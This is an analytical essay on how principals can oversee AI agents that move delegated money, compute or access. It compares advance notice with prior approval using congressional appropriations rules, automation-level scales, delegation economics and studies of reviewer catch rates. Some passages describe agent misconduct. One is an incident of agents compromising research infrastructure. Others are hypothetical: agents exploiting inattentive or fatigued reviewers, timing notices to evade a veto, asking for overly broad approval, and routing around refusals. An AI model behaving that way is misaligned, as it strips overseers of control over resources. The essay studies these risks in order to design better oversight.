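# Notification or Prior Approval When AI Agents Move Delegated Resources

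## Delegated resources and who may move them

Delegating resources means handing another party money, computing power or access rights for a stated purpose. The party that hands them over and sets the terms for their use is the principal, and the party that acts with them is the agent. Both terms are old in law and economics, where the agent is usually a manager, a broker or a government department. Today the agent may also be software. Any agent may find a better use for the resources it holds, so the principal has to decide beforehand whether the agent may move them and report it afterwards, must announce the move and wait, or must ask first.

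Suppose a company gives an AI agent two weeks to improve its speech-recognition software. The agent gets $20,000 to buy recordings, 64 processors on the company's computing cluster, and permission to read a store of customer calls. By the fourth day, its results suggest that further training will help little. A translation team has a promising experiment waiting in the queue for processors. The agent can see the queue, and its rights on the cluster happen to let it start jobs under any project's name. It could lend the translation team 40 processors and mention the loan in its next summary. It could post a message that the loan will start the next morning unless someone objects. Or it could ask the speech project's manager and wait for a reply before moving any processors. The company might well gain from the loan, but the manager may know that the speech project has a contractual deadline,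 or that another department paid for the processors on the condition that only this project use them.

The money, the processors and the permission are all delegated resources: the agent holds them on terms that somebody else set. Reallocation means using them for another purpose, or withholding them from the purpose they were given for. The second half of that definition is easy to forget. An agent that let its 64 processors stand idle because it thought the project pointless would also have overruled the manager, though it had spent nothing elsewhere. (American law has a word for an executive that does this with appropriated money, impoundment.)

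*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), defines an AI agent by a loop in which a language model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions. The harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where the loop halts until a person agrees. Without such a checkpoint, an agent may be able to make a payment it has planned without anyone's approval. According to *How are AI Agents used?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents can already execute code and make financial transactions, often with minimal human oversight.

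### How Congress hands out money

The US Congress has unusually detailed rules on who may move which funds. They start from a sentence in the Constitution, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), that no money may leave the Treasury except under an appropriation made by law. An appropriation is legal permission to spend a certain amount, for certain purposes, within a certain time. Congress considers appropriations every year, for a fiscal year that runs from October 1 to September 30. One act gave the Department of Defense $839.2 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

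Congress cannot list every purchase in advance on that scale. *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023), an overview from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains that Congress provides the money in lump sums instead. Each lump sum is one unnumbered paragraph of the law and corresponds to one account. Each account contains one or more "programs, projects or activities", the units in which officials plan their work.

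The law sets the accounts, but the split among programs usually appears only in tables in the reports that accompany the bill. Those tables generally do not bind an agency as the text of an act does. Agencies mostly treat them as binding anyway, because Congress may use the next appropriations act to penalize an agency that ignores them.

Three bodies watch over what happens after the law passes:

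- The House and Senate Appropriations Committees write the bills and the tables, and they receive the notices that agencies must send when they move money.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the President's budget office. It apportions the money, that is, releases it by time period, function or program so that an agency does not run out early. It also clears agencies' reprogramming requests, and wants the supporting information five working days ahead.
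- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits for Congress and issues decisions on whether an agency had the legal right to spend what it spent.

An agency thus answers to two overseers with different interests, one of them inside its own branch of government. The AI agent in the speech project may be in a similar position, answering to both a project manager and the people who run the cluster.

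### Four levels of discretion

Riccard and Fiorentino arrange the moves open to an agency in four levels, according to which boundary the money crosses.

An agency may shift money among expenses such as salaries, rent and contracts inside one program without telling Congress in advance. The purpose statute limits these shifts by requiring agencies to spend appropriations only on the purposes for which Congress made them. Since no law lists every permitted expense, GAO has a three-part test for expenses not named in the appropriation. The expense must contribute directly to the purpose of the appropriation or to an authorized function of the agency; no law may prohibit it; and no other appropriation may already provide for it. In the speech project, paying someone to transcribe recordings would pass easily, even though the manager spoke only of buying them. Renting extra processors with the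 same money would probably fail the third part, because the company provides for processors separately.

**Moving money between programs in one account** is called reprogramming, the use of money for "purposes other than those contemplated at the time of appropriation". An agency may generally do this unless a statute restricts it, and GAO regards the power as implicit in an agency's responsibility to manage its funds. Congress often requires advance notice of moves above a certain size, and of some moves of any size, such as creating or eliminating a program. If the company had given the AI agent a single budget for speech and translation, with a suggested split, the loan of processors would count as reprogramming.

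Moving money **between accounts in one agency** is a transfer, which the law forbids unless a statute specifically authorizes it. Without that authority, an agency may not use a surplus in one account to cover a shortage in another, or take money from a project it thinks unimportant for a more important one that a different account funds. Authority to transfer usually comes with limits. For fiscal 2023, the Department of Homeland Security could move up to 5 percent of an appropriation to another of its accounts after 30 days' notice, but no account could grow by more than 10 percent through these transfers. The loan of processors belongs at this level if translation has its own budget.

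Moving money to another agency's account also requires legal authority. In the same year, Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to transfer up to $368 million of its Great Lakes restoration money to any federal department that would carry out the work. The closest equivalent in the speech project would be lending the processors to another company.

An agency may reprogram money within an account unless a law forbids it, but it may transfer money between accounts only if a law allows it. Which default applies depends on where Congress drew the account boundaries, not on the size or merit of the move. An agency may therefore be free to reprogram a large sum after giving notice, yet have no right to transfer a small one to a plainly better use. Similarly, a principal who delegates to an AI agent would settle much of the decision about later moves by choosing between one large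 budget and several small ones.

Unless Congress provides otherwise, transferred money also remains subject to the purposes and limits of the law that first appropriated it, including its expiration date. An agency that moves one-year money into an account with no time limit in order to keep it longer is "parking" funds, which GAO holds to be illegal without specific authority. The same principle suits access rights. If customers agreed that the company could use their calls to improve speech recognition, the recordings should remain subject to that condition in any other project, whoever approved the move.

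### What AI agents now run

The best public figures on agents' use of resources come from OpenAI, which has begun to measure how its own researchers work. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the median had reached $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), which cites a later OpenAI post. The median thus doubled twice in about two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, and more than two thirds of the researchers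 averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once.

The $2,400 is the list price of running the agents and doesn't measure how much money they could spend on other things. OpenAI is also far from typical. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that somewhat more than 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other work, managed three or more agents simultaneously at some point in a week.

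Even where agents are heavily used, people may still decide where resources go. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it in August; people set the priorities and decided what to scale or pause. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic has described a case in which its model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. So for now, an AI agent that lends out processors on its own judgment is more a case to prepare for than ordinary practice.

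Computing power moves easily to other uses once somebody has a reason to move it. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training workloads that OpenAI analyzed, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent over the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. OpenAI says researchers found other uses for processors they could no longer use for Astra. People made these reallocations, and nothing suggests that they broke a rule.

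### Where the comparison with government holds, and where it fails

Congress is a useful comparison because it also has to commit resources before it knows what will happen, and the agencies it funds later learn things it did not know. Riccard and Fiorentino mention wars, natural disasters and recessions as reasons why agencies need room to adjust. The same logic applies to the speech project, although the surprise there was only a disappointing result on the fourth day. Congress has also applied free discretion, notice and outright prohibition to the same agencies at the same time, so their effects can be compared. However, the appropriations committees do not publish the reprogramming notices they receive, and outsiders know much more about the rules than about how the committees respond.

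Time is the most obvious difference, and the congressional waiting periods are the part that would fit a company worst. Agencies often have to give notice 15, 30 or 45 days ahead. Fifteen days is longer than the whole speech project, and at the October rate, one OpenAI researcher's agents would run for some 85 workdays in that time. Congress can also be very late with its own decisions. In November 2025, six weeks into the fiscal year, it passed a stopgap funding law that had to cover agencies under nine of the twelve regular appropriations bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025).

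The number of agents also matters. A federal department has one head, who can be held accountable for it, and a limited number of accounts. An AI agent can run in many copies and start other agents, which OpenAI includes in its counts of simultaneous agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents on leading models at once. Copies of one model with similar instructions are likely to make similar judgments, so the same mistake about what counts as a better use could affect many budgets on the same day. A rule applied to each agent's moves separately would not account for their total.

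An AI agent also has no constitutional standing. The executive branch acts as Congress's agent in matters of money, but it is also a branch of government with an elected head. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025), the Constitution gives Congress the power of the purse but says nothing as specific about the President's role in budgeting, which rests mainly on statutes. Even so, according to the Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025), President Trump began issuing orders in January 2025 meant to bring past and future federal spending into line with the administration's priorities. An AI agent has no comparable claim to authority against the company that runs it. The manager of the speech project can rewrite the agent's terms in an afternoon, without a new law or the agent's consent.

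The last difference is that software can stop an AI agent, whereas a law on its own does not stop a payment. In fiscal 2009 the Department of Homeland Security reprogrammed $5.1 million to cover a shortfall in the Secret Service's protection of presidential candidates, and failed to give the committees the required 15 days' notice. By the time GAO ruled in 2010 that the money had not been legally available, the department had spent it. A computing cluster can refuse a job when an agent submits it, but only if somebody has set the limit correctly. In the speech project nobody had, so the agent could start jobs under any project's name. OpenAI intervened only after a breach. In July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on July 20 it shut down the service in which its training ran, later restoring it with significant new restrictions. The shutdown caused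 a sharp fall in the computing power going to reinforcement learning, the kind of training affected, while research teams rebuilt their workflows.

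## Notification, approval and the forms between them

In everyday speech, an agent that reports a move has "notified" its principal, whether the message came a day before the move or a day after. Only the earlier message leaves time to object. "Approval" is just as loose, since it can mean consent to one loan of processors or to any loan the agent may think of. Three questions separate the arrangements more exactly:

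1. When does the principal learn of the move?
2. Who must act to stop the move, or to allow it?
3. What does the principal's silence mean?

| Arrangement | When the principal learns | Who must act | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand with records | On checking the records, if ever | The principal, to find the move and reverse it | The move stands |
| Notice after the fact | Soon after the move | The principal, to reverse it | The move stands |
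| Advance notice | A fixed time before the move | The principal, to stop it | The move goes ahead |
| Prior approval | Before the move | The principal, to allow it | The move does not happen |
| Prohibition | Only if someone asks to change the rule | Whoever can change the rule | The ban stands |

If the agent has a free hand and only has to keep records, the manager of the speech project has to check those records to find out about the loan of processors. If the agent has to give notice after the fact, it must send the manager a message. Either way, the loan has already happened, and the manager may be able to reverse it only in part, because the translation team can return the processors but not the hours it has used.

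With advance notice, the agent may make the loan once a waiting period ends unless the manager stops it, whereas with prior approval it must wait for the manager to agree, however long that takes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to show users that the agent pauses if they don't respond to a request. Software may also end a pending request after a set time. If the request then lapses, the arrangement is still prior approval, but if the software treats the lack of response as a yes, the arrangement is only advance notice, even if the screen had a button marked "Approve".

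Under a prohibition, someone has to change the rule before the agent may act, even if the manager approves, just as Congress has to pass a law before an agency may transfer money between accounts. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a software control system that separates approval from prohibition. The system checks each action an AI agent proposes, and permits it, denies it or defers it to a person. If the person approves a deferred action, the system records the approval and checks the action against its policy again, so approval cannot override a rule that forbids the action.

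A principal can also enforce a prohibition by removing the agent's means of breaking it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish an AI agent's agency, its capacity to carry out what it intends, from its autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it work without a user's involvement. An agent with only a calculator may have high autonomy because it runs unsupervised, while one with many tools may have little because it often has to stop and ask. A hard cap, enforced by the cluster itself, would reduce the speech agent's agency. A duty to ask would reduce its autonomy but leave it able to make the loan without asking.

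### Levels of automation

Engineers drew most of these distinctions long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share control of remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their work gave rise to a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything without help, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, prints a simplified version from 1992, in which the levels that matter for reallocation run as follows:

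- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. This is prior approval.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead. This is advance notice.
- Level 7: the computer acts and must then inform the person. This is notice after the fact.
- Level 8: the computer acts and informs the person only if asked, much like a free hand with records.
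- Level 9: the computer acts and decides for itself whether to inform the person.

None of the five arrangements corresponds to level 9. A principal has little reason to choose that level but can easily adopt it by accident. An AI agent that writes its own daily summary and decides what to mention works at level 9 unless something else keeps a record.

Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), argues that the scale lacked a level important for both theory and practice, and adds it as level 6.5. At this level, the computer tells the person what it is about to do and then does it, giving them no chance to veto. An agent that posts "lending 40 processors to translation now" is at level 6.5. The message keeps the loan from surprising the manager but gives the manager no control over it.

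The stages of a decision can also have different levels of automation. As Inagaki recounts, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into gathering information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A committee of the US National Research Council applied this division to air traffic control, and favored a high level of automation for gathering and analyzing information but wanted human controllers to make most of the decisions. The speech agent could likewise find the idle processors, estimate what the translation team would gain from them and draft the loan without asking anyone. The choice between notice and approval concerns only whether it may then carry out the loan without asking.

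### Autonomy scales for AI agents

Recent scales for AI agents describe how the user and the agent work together over a whole task. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it with the agent, and a consultant advises an agent that leads it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the same five levels.

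An approver hears from the agent only when the agent cannot proceed alone, for example because it needs a password or a signature on a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval, so this role combines prior approval for some actions with a free hand for the rest. An observer can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency switch that stops everything, but cannot give the agent any input. This is a harsh form of a free hand with records, because the manager could not cancel the loan of processors without also halting the work on speech.

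Neither role gives the user a fixed time to veto a particular action. In Feng and colleagues' example of an approver, a research agent comes closest when it displays its plan without seeking feedback on it, which resembles Inagaki's level 6.5. The same agent asks for a key to an analysis tool and, if the user has none to give, changes the analysis to work without the tool. That seems sensible for research, but for resources it could defeat the purpose of asking, because an agent that failed to get one team's processors might look for another's.

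Labels can mislead because scales use them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which "AI as a consultant" is level 2 and the AI acts only when a person invokes it. On Feng's scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent takes the initiative. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and matches each to a rough range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Level 4 is therefore the highest level on one scale and the second-highest on another. A company policy that allows agents "level 4 autonomy" would not specify what the speech agent should do if the manager doesn't answer.

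Some software lets users choose what happens if they don't respond. According to its documentation, *Auto Drive*, a tool for running AI agents, can run its prepared commands immediately, after a countdown of 10 or 60 seconds, or only after the user confirms. The default is the 10-second countdown, so a user who never opens the settings gets only 10 seconds' advance notice.

### Hard cases

Suppose the manager tells the agent that it may lend up to 20 idle processors overnight to any project in the company. The manager has approved the rule in advance, but not the individual loans. If the agent must report each loan, the arrangement is notice after the fact. If not, the agent has a free hand. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls the set of actions that such a rule permits a "delegation envelope", and points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than every action.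 To fall inside the envelope, an action must, roughly, fit the meaning of the task, rest on sufficient evidence, follow the required procedure and have the institution's authority behind it. The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. Often a system can only estimate whether an action meets these conditions, and it then needs more confidence for more severe actions. An agent that is fairly sure the rule covers a loan of two processors could go ahead, but the same confidence would not be enough for sharing customers' calls.

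A standing approval also needs a default for moves that nobody anticipated. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks whatever a rule forbids, passes whatever a rule allows, and sends everything else to a person. Feng's approver role largely reverses this default, because the agent goes ahead unless the action is on the user's list or the agent recognizes it as consequential. Feng and colleagues concede that agents may struggle to recognize such actions reliably. If a university partner asked to borrow processors and no rule covered the loan, the gate would hold it for a person to decide, but an agent with only an approver might let it through.

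It seems better to count a message as advance notice only if it reaches somebody with the authority and the time to object. If the agent posts a message the evening before the loan and the manager is on leave, the manager learns of the loan only after it has happened. The agent could ask for confirmation that someone has read the message. That would not amount to approval, since the reader could confirm, say nothing more and let the loan start.

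Silence can be a good reason to act. Inagaki describes a system in combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control to avoid the crash. A pilot who fails to react has probably missed the danger or cannot respond, and hardly any pilot would object to the rescue. The manager's silence about a loan is much weaker evidence, because the manager may have agreed or may have been away.

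Suppose the agent announces its loans and usually drops one if the manager objects, though no rule requires it to. (Committees of Congress rely on a similar custom when they put a hold on an agency's plans.) The manager can stop most loans, but the agent decides which objections count, so this is still level 6.5. The custom is likely to fail when it matters most, because the agent will be readiest to overrule the manager when it is most confident, and it may be confident because it doesn't know about the contractual deadline. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that the software around the agents enforce the limits instead, for example through approval checkpoints. If the cluster enforces the manager's veto, the arrangement counts as full advance notice.

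An agent can also ask for approval so broad that it hardly limits what the agent may do. "May I rebalance computing resources where this improves productivity?" sounds like a request for prior approval, but a yes would cover the loan of 40 processors, a loan of all 64, and much else. The manager would give it without learning of any particular move, leaving the agent to decide which moves to make. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) requires the agent to prepare the action and state exactly what it will do and what will change before asking. For the loan, the agent would state the number of processors, the borrower, the dates and the effect on the speech project.

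*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the tool, its settings and the risk assessment when an agent requests approval, then resumes from the saved copy after approval. An agent therefore could not get approval for 40 processors and then lend 60. But if the speech project's deadline is brought forward while the request is waiting, the loan may no longer be wise by the time the manager approves it. The second check in *Faramesh* would catch this only if somebody had written the deadline into the policy or the system's record of current conditions.

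In the last case, a second AI system answers requests for the manager. Feng and colleagues define the user as the human or AI that first requests an agent's services, so an AI system could be the approver on their scale. But the manager set the terms for the processors and remains the principal. The reviewing system is a second agent with standing approval to grant requests. The first agent must wait for an answer, while the manager gets notice afterward or only a record. The review may still be useful if its catch rate, the share of bad requests it refuses, is high enough. But if both systems run on the same model, the reviewer may make the same mistake that led to the request.

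### Is advance notice only approval with a different default?

Under both advance notice and prior approval, the manager receives a message before the move and can answer yes or no, so the two are arguably the same rule with different defaults. A manager who reads every message carefully and in time will stop the same loans under either rule, and the rules will differ only in timing.

Inagaki nevertheless holds that people keep the final say only up to level 5, and that level 6 violates the principle that they should have it. This limit is too strict for an attentive manager, whose veto is final, but it fits better when the manager misses some messages.

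Suppose the manager of the speech project receives 20 proposals over several months and overlooks one message in four. The manager would accept 18 proposals, each worth $200 to the company, and refuse the other two, each of which would cost $3,000 through a missed deadline. Under advance notice, an average of 0.5 bad loans go ahead unread, at a cost of $1,500. Under prior approval, an average of 4.5 good loans do not happen, at a cost of $900.

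More generally, let *u* be the share of messages the manager overlooks, *b* the share of proposals the manager would refuse, *H* the harm from a bad move and *G* the gain from a good one. Inattention costs *ubH* per proposal under advance notice and *u*(1 − *b*)*G* under prior approval. Advance notice is cheaper when *bH* is less than (1 − *b*)*G*, or in the example, when a bad loan costs less than $1,800. Because *u* multiplies both costs, it affects how much the choice of default matters but not which default is better.

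This calculation assumes that the manager would be equally inattentive under both rules, which is doubtful because inattention harms different people under each. If the manager misses a notice and a bad loan goes through, the speech project suffers. The translation team already has its processors and no reason to check whether the manager saw the message. If the manager misses a request and a good loan is held up, the translation team suffers, and somebody on it will probably call the manager. Prior approval thus shifts the harm from inattention to the people who want the move and can do something about the delay, whereas advance notice leaves it with a principal who may not know there is a problem.

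The advantage disappears if the manager responds to pressure by approving requests unread. Both *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warn that people do this when requests come too often. In the example, a manager who approves every request they would otherwise have overlooked loses $1,500, the same as under advance notice. Prior approval and advance notice are therefore equivalent when the manager is perfectly attentive or approves requests automatically, but not when overlooked requests go unanswered.

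A misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could exploit either weakness. Feng and colleagues suggest that such an agent might gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. Under advance notice, it could act without persuading anyone, by posting its message when the manager was busy and letting the waiting period run out.

Prior approval can be faster than notification. If the manager answers in ten minutes, the translation team can have the processors that afternoon, whereas a notice period lasts until morning unless the manager can waive it, as Auto Drive allows with a key. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* also lets the agent work on other tasks while it waits for an answer and notifies it when the answer arrives, although the translation team still has to wait.

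In simulations of an emergency at a nuclear plant, Inagaki, Furukawa and Niwa also found that the default matters. A tube had burst in a steam generator, and the coolant flow in one pipe had to be shut off. The simulations varied how reliable the operators and the automation were. Level 6, action unless vetoed, gave the shortest expected time. Level 7, action followed by a report, put the least mental load on the operator. Level 5, approval first, was best on neither measure. But shutting the pipe was necessary in that emergency, while a manager considering a loan has to decide whether it should happen at all, which favors approval more than the simulations do.

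The better default may also change as time runs out. Inagaki analyzed engine failure during takeoff, when pilots should brake if the aircraft is below a critical speed and otherwise take off. They have one or two seconds to recognize the failure, decide and start braking. In a mathematical model that allowed for false alarms and human error, the pilot should decide while the aircraft is far below the critical speed, but the computer should decide just short of that speed if the pilot might hesitate. A manager could similarly require approval for a loan of processors on the fourth day of the speech project, but accept an hour's notice on the last afternoon, when the speech work is finished and the processors would otherwise be idle.

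## What prior approval catches and what it costs

Prior approval protects a principal only if the reviewer refuses bad requests, and it takes reading time and causes delay even when every request is good. The obvious alternative is a hard cap, which needs no reviewer. Whether review is better than a cap depends on how often the reviewer catches bad requests and how far the agent's preferences differ from the principal's. Economists have a simple model for comparing the two.

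### Caps and review in the economics of delegation

Bengt Holmström described the problem in his 1977 thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). An agent knows something the principal doesn't, but wants something slightly different. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) explains that the principal gains by letting the agent choose among many options, but that an agent with that much freedom may pursue its own objectives too aggressively. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study a principal who cannot commit to paying the agent according to its choice. The principal can only fix a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks the one it likes best. This model fits an AI agent better than it fits most employees, because companies don't pay AI agents bonuses.

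Suppose the right amount to spend on recordings for the speech project is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $20,000. Only the agent knows the right amount, but it always wants to spend $4,000 more, perhaps because its training rewarded accuracy and ignored cost. If $20,000 is one unit, the agent's excess *b* is 0.2. The manager's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount, so an error of $4,000 is four times as bad as an error of $2,000.

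With a free hand, the agent overspends by *b* every time, and the loss is *b*², or 0.04.

The best cap is 1 − *b*, or $16,000. *Random Cap* (Jia 2026) gives the same cap on a shifted scale. If the right amount is below $12,000, the cap does not bind and the agent overspends by $4,000. If the right amount is above $12,000, the agent spends exactly $16,000. This may be up to $4,000 too much or too little, but it is correct on average. When the cap binds, the agent would spend too much on average under a higher cap and too little under a lower one.

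The cap fails to bind with probability 1 − 2*b*, at a loss of *b*² each time. Where it binds, the error ranges evenly from −*b* to *b*, which adds (2/3)*b*³ to the expected loss. The total is

*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + (2/3)*b*³ = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³

for any *b* up to 1/2. In the example it comes to about 0.029.

Now suppose the agent must ask before each purchase. Each review adds *c* to the loss, whatever the answer. With probability *q*, the reviewer catches the excess and the agent spends the right amount. Otherwise, the agent spends what it wanted. The expected loss is *c* + (1 − *q*)*b*². Compared with letting the agent spend what it wants, a cap removes a share 4*b*/3 of the loss, and review removes a share *q* if *c* is zero. Even then, review beats the cap only if *q* exceeds 4*b*/3, which is about 27 percent in the example. A positive *c* raises that threshold by *c*/*b*².

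| Agent's excess | Best cap | Loss with a free hand | Loss under the cap | Catch rate that free review must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (*b* = 0.05) | $19,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 7% |
| $2,000 (*b* = 0.1) | $18,000 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 13% |
| $4,000 (*b* = 0.2) | $16,000 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 27% |
| $6,000 (*b* = 0.3) | $14,000 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 40% |
| $10,000 (*b* = 0.5) | $10,000 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 67% |

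A poor reviewer can therefore do better than a cap when the agent's preferences are close to the principal's, although neither then helps much. In the last row, the agent always spends $10,000, whatever it knows.

Several assumptions favor review. The reviewer never refuses a good request and can work out the right amount after catching a bad one, whereas many real reviewers can only say no. The agent also doesn't pad its requests in anticipation of cuts. Another assumption, that the principal must choose between review and a cap, favors the cap. A principal could use both, so that the cap still applies when the reviewer misses a bad request. The loss is then *c* + (1 − *q*)(*b*² − (4/3)*b*³), and if *c* is zero, adding review helps at any catch rate above zero. A weak reviewer is a bad substitute for a cap but may be worth adding to one if *c* is small.

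A cap is not always the best limit either. In *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, Melumad and Shibano (1991) find that if the agent's bias varies strongly with the circumstances, the principal may do best to permit only two amounts. Alonso and Matouschek find that permitting a continuous range is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Jia shows that the best limit also depends on which amounts are likely to be right. In the speech project, suppose the right amount is either $8,000 or $18,000, with equal chances, and the agent always wants $2,000 more than the right amount. If the manager permits only those two amounts, the agent will always pick the right one, because it is closer to what the agent wants. No cap can ensure this, because one high enough to permit $18,000 would also let the agent choose $10,000 when $8,000 is right.

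The model takes the catch rate as given, but Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, help explain it. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who hasn't learned enough to judge a proposal often does best to accept the agent's recommendation, so an overloaded manager may keep the right to refuse while the agent in effect decides. They also find that a principal who looks into everything discourages the agent from searching for good proposals, since the principal may overrule the agent. This discouragement is less certain for software. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, AI agents are designed to try another path after a refusal.

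### How many bad requests people refuse

The largest test of human reviewers comes from Anthropic, whose programming tool Claude Code long asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

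The testers stopped 143 of the planted commands, or 13.6 percent. An automated check, in which a language model reviews each action the agent proposes, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. These included 800 that the testers had approved, and 110 got past both. Adding the testers as a second line of review would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone, which is little reason to interrupt people.

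A catch rate of 13.6 percent is about half of what review needs to beat the cap in the example, and would be enough only if the agent wanted at most about $2,000 too much. The automated check's catch rate is high enough in every row of the table, and at *b* = 0.2 the check would reduce the loss to about 0.004 plus the cost of running it. The comparison is loose because a command that wipes a disk differs from a purchase that is somewhat too large, and may be easier to recognize.

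People also stopped fewer of the planted commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early to only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Developers call this approval fatigue. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A run of approvals may therefore come from habit or haste instead of growing trust in the agent.

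Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. A perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97 percent of the commands were harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users aren't reading the prompts. It is more telling that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 user reports about agents and files, and finds that automatic approval was a contributing cause in 80 of them. Some of these users knew the risk and accepted it because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

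The same Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. They can evidently be critical when a request describes a whole piece of work and doesn't come every minute. But the 39 percent doesn't measure the share of bad plans they catch, because a user may reject a safe plan in favor of a different design, and nobody knows how many bad plans users accept.

### What the Anthropic study can show

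The planted commands are the study's main strength. Anthropic knew which requests were bad, which is rarely possible in ordinary use, and both kinds of reviewer judged the same ones.

However, the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose. A developer whose own database was at stake might check commands more carefully, or might check them less carefully because, unlike the testers, they would not be under evaluation. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

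The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a useless check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic sells the product, and it published the result to explain why the automated check would become the default. These weaknesses make the size of the gap more doubtful than its direction, because only a very large bias could turn 143 into 937.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe. But he notes that the check still let 11 percent of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

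People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of these overreaching actions.

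For a second group, a model let eight of the required actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 54 percent of the overreach. They did not review better with fewer prompts, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation, at least in a study that took about 11 minutes. Some participants may have liked what the assistant proposed. Among those who decided on every action, 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent let the assistant post publicly that they were traveling.

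A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about overreach, they approved two thirds of the requests.

The gap between 14 and 60 percent most likely reflects how often bad requests appeared. They made up seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a session that might contain more than 50 prompts. Someone who has just refused a lounge pass will look more closely at the next purchase. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies differed in many other ways, including the participants and the wording of the prompts. If it is right, reviewers become less reliable when an agent makes few mistakes, and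 a catch rate measured while mistakes are frequent will overstate the rate once they become rare.

### Automated approvers

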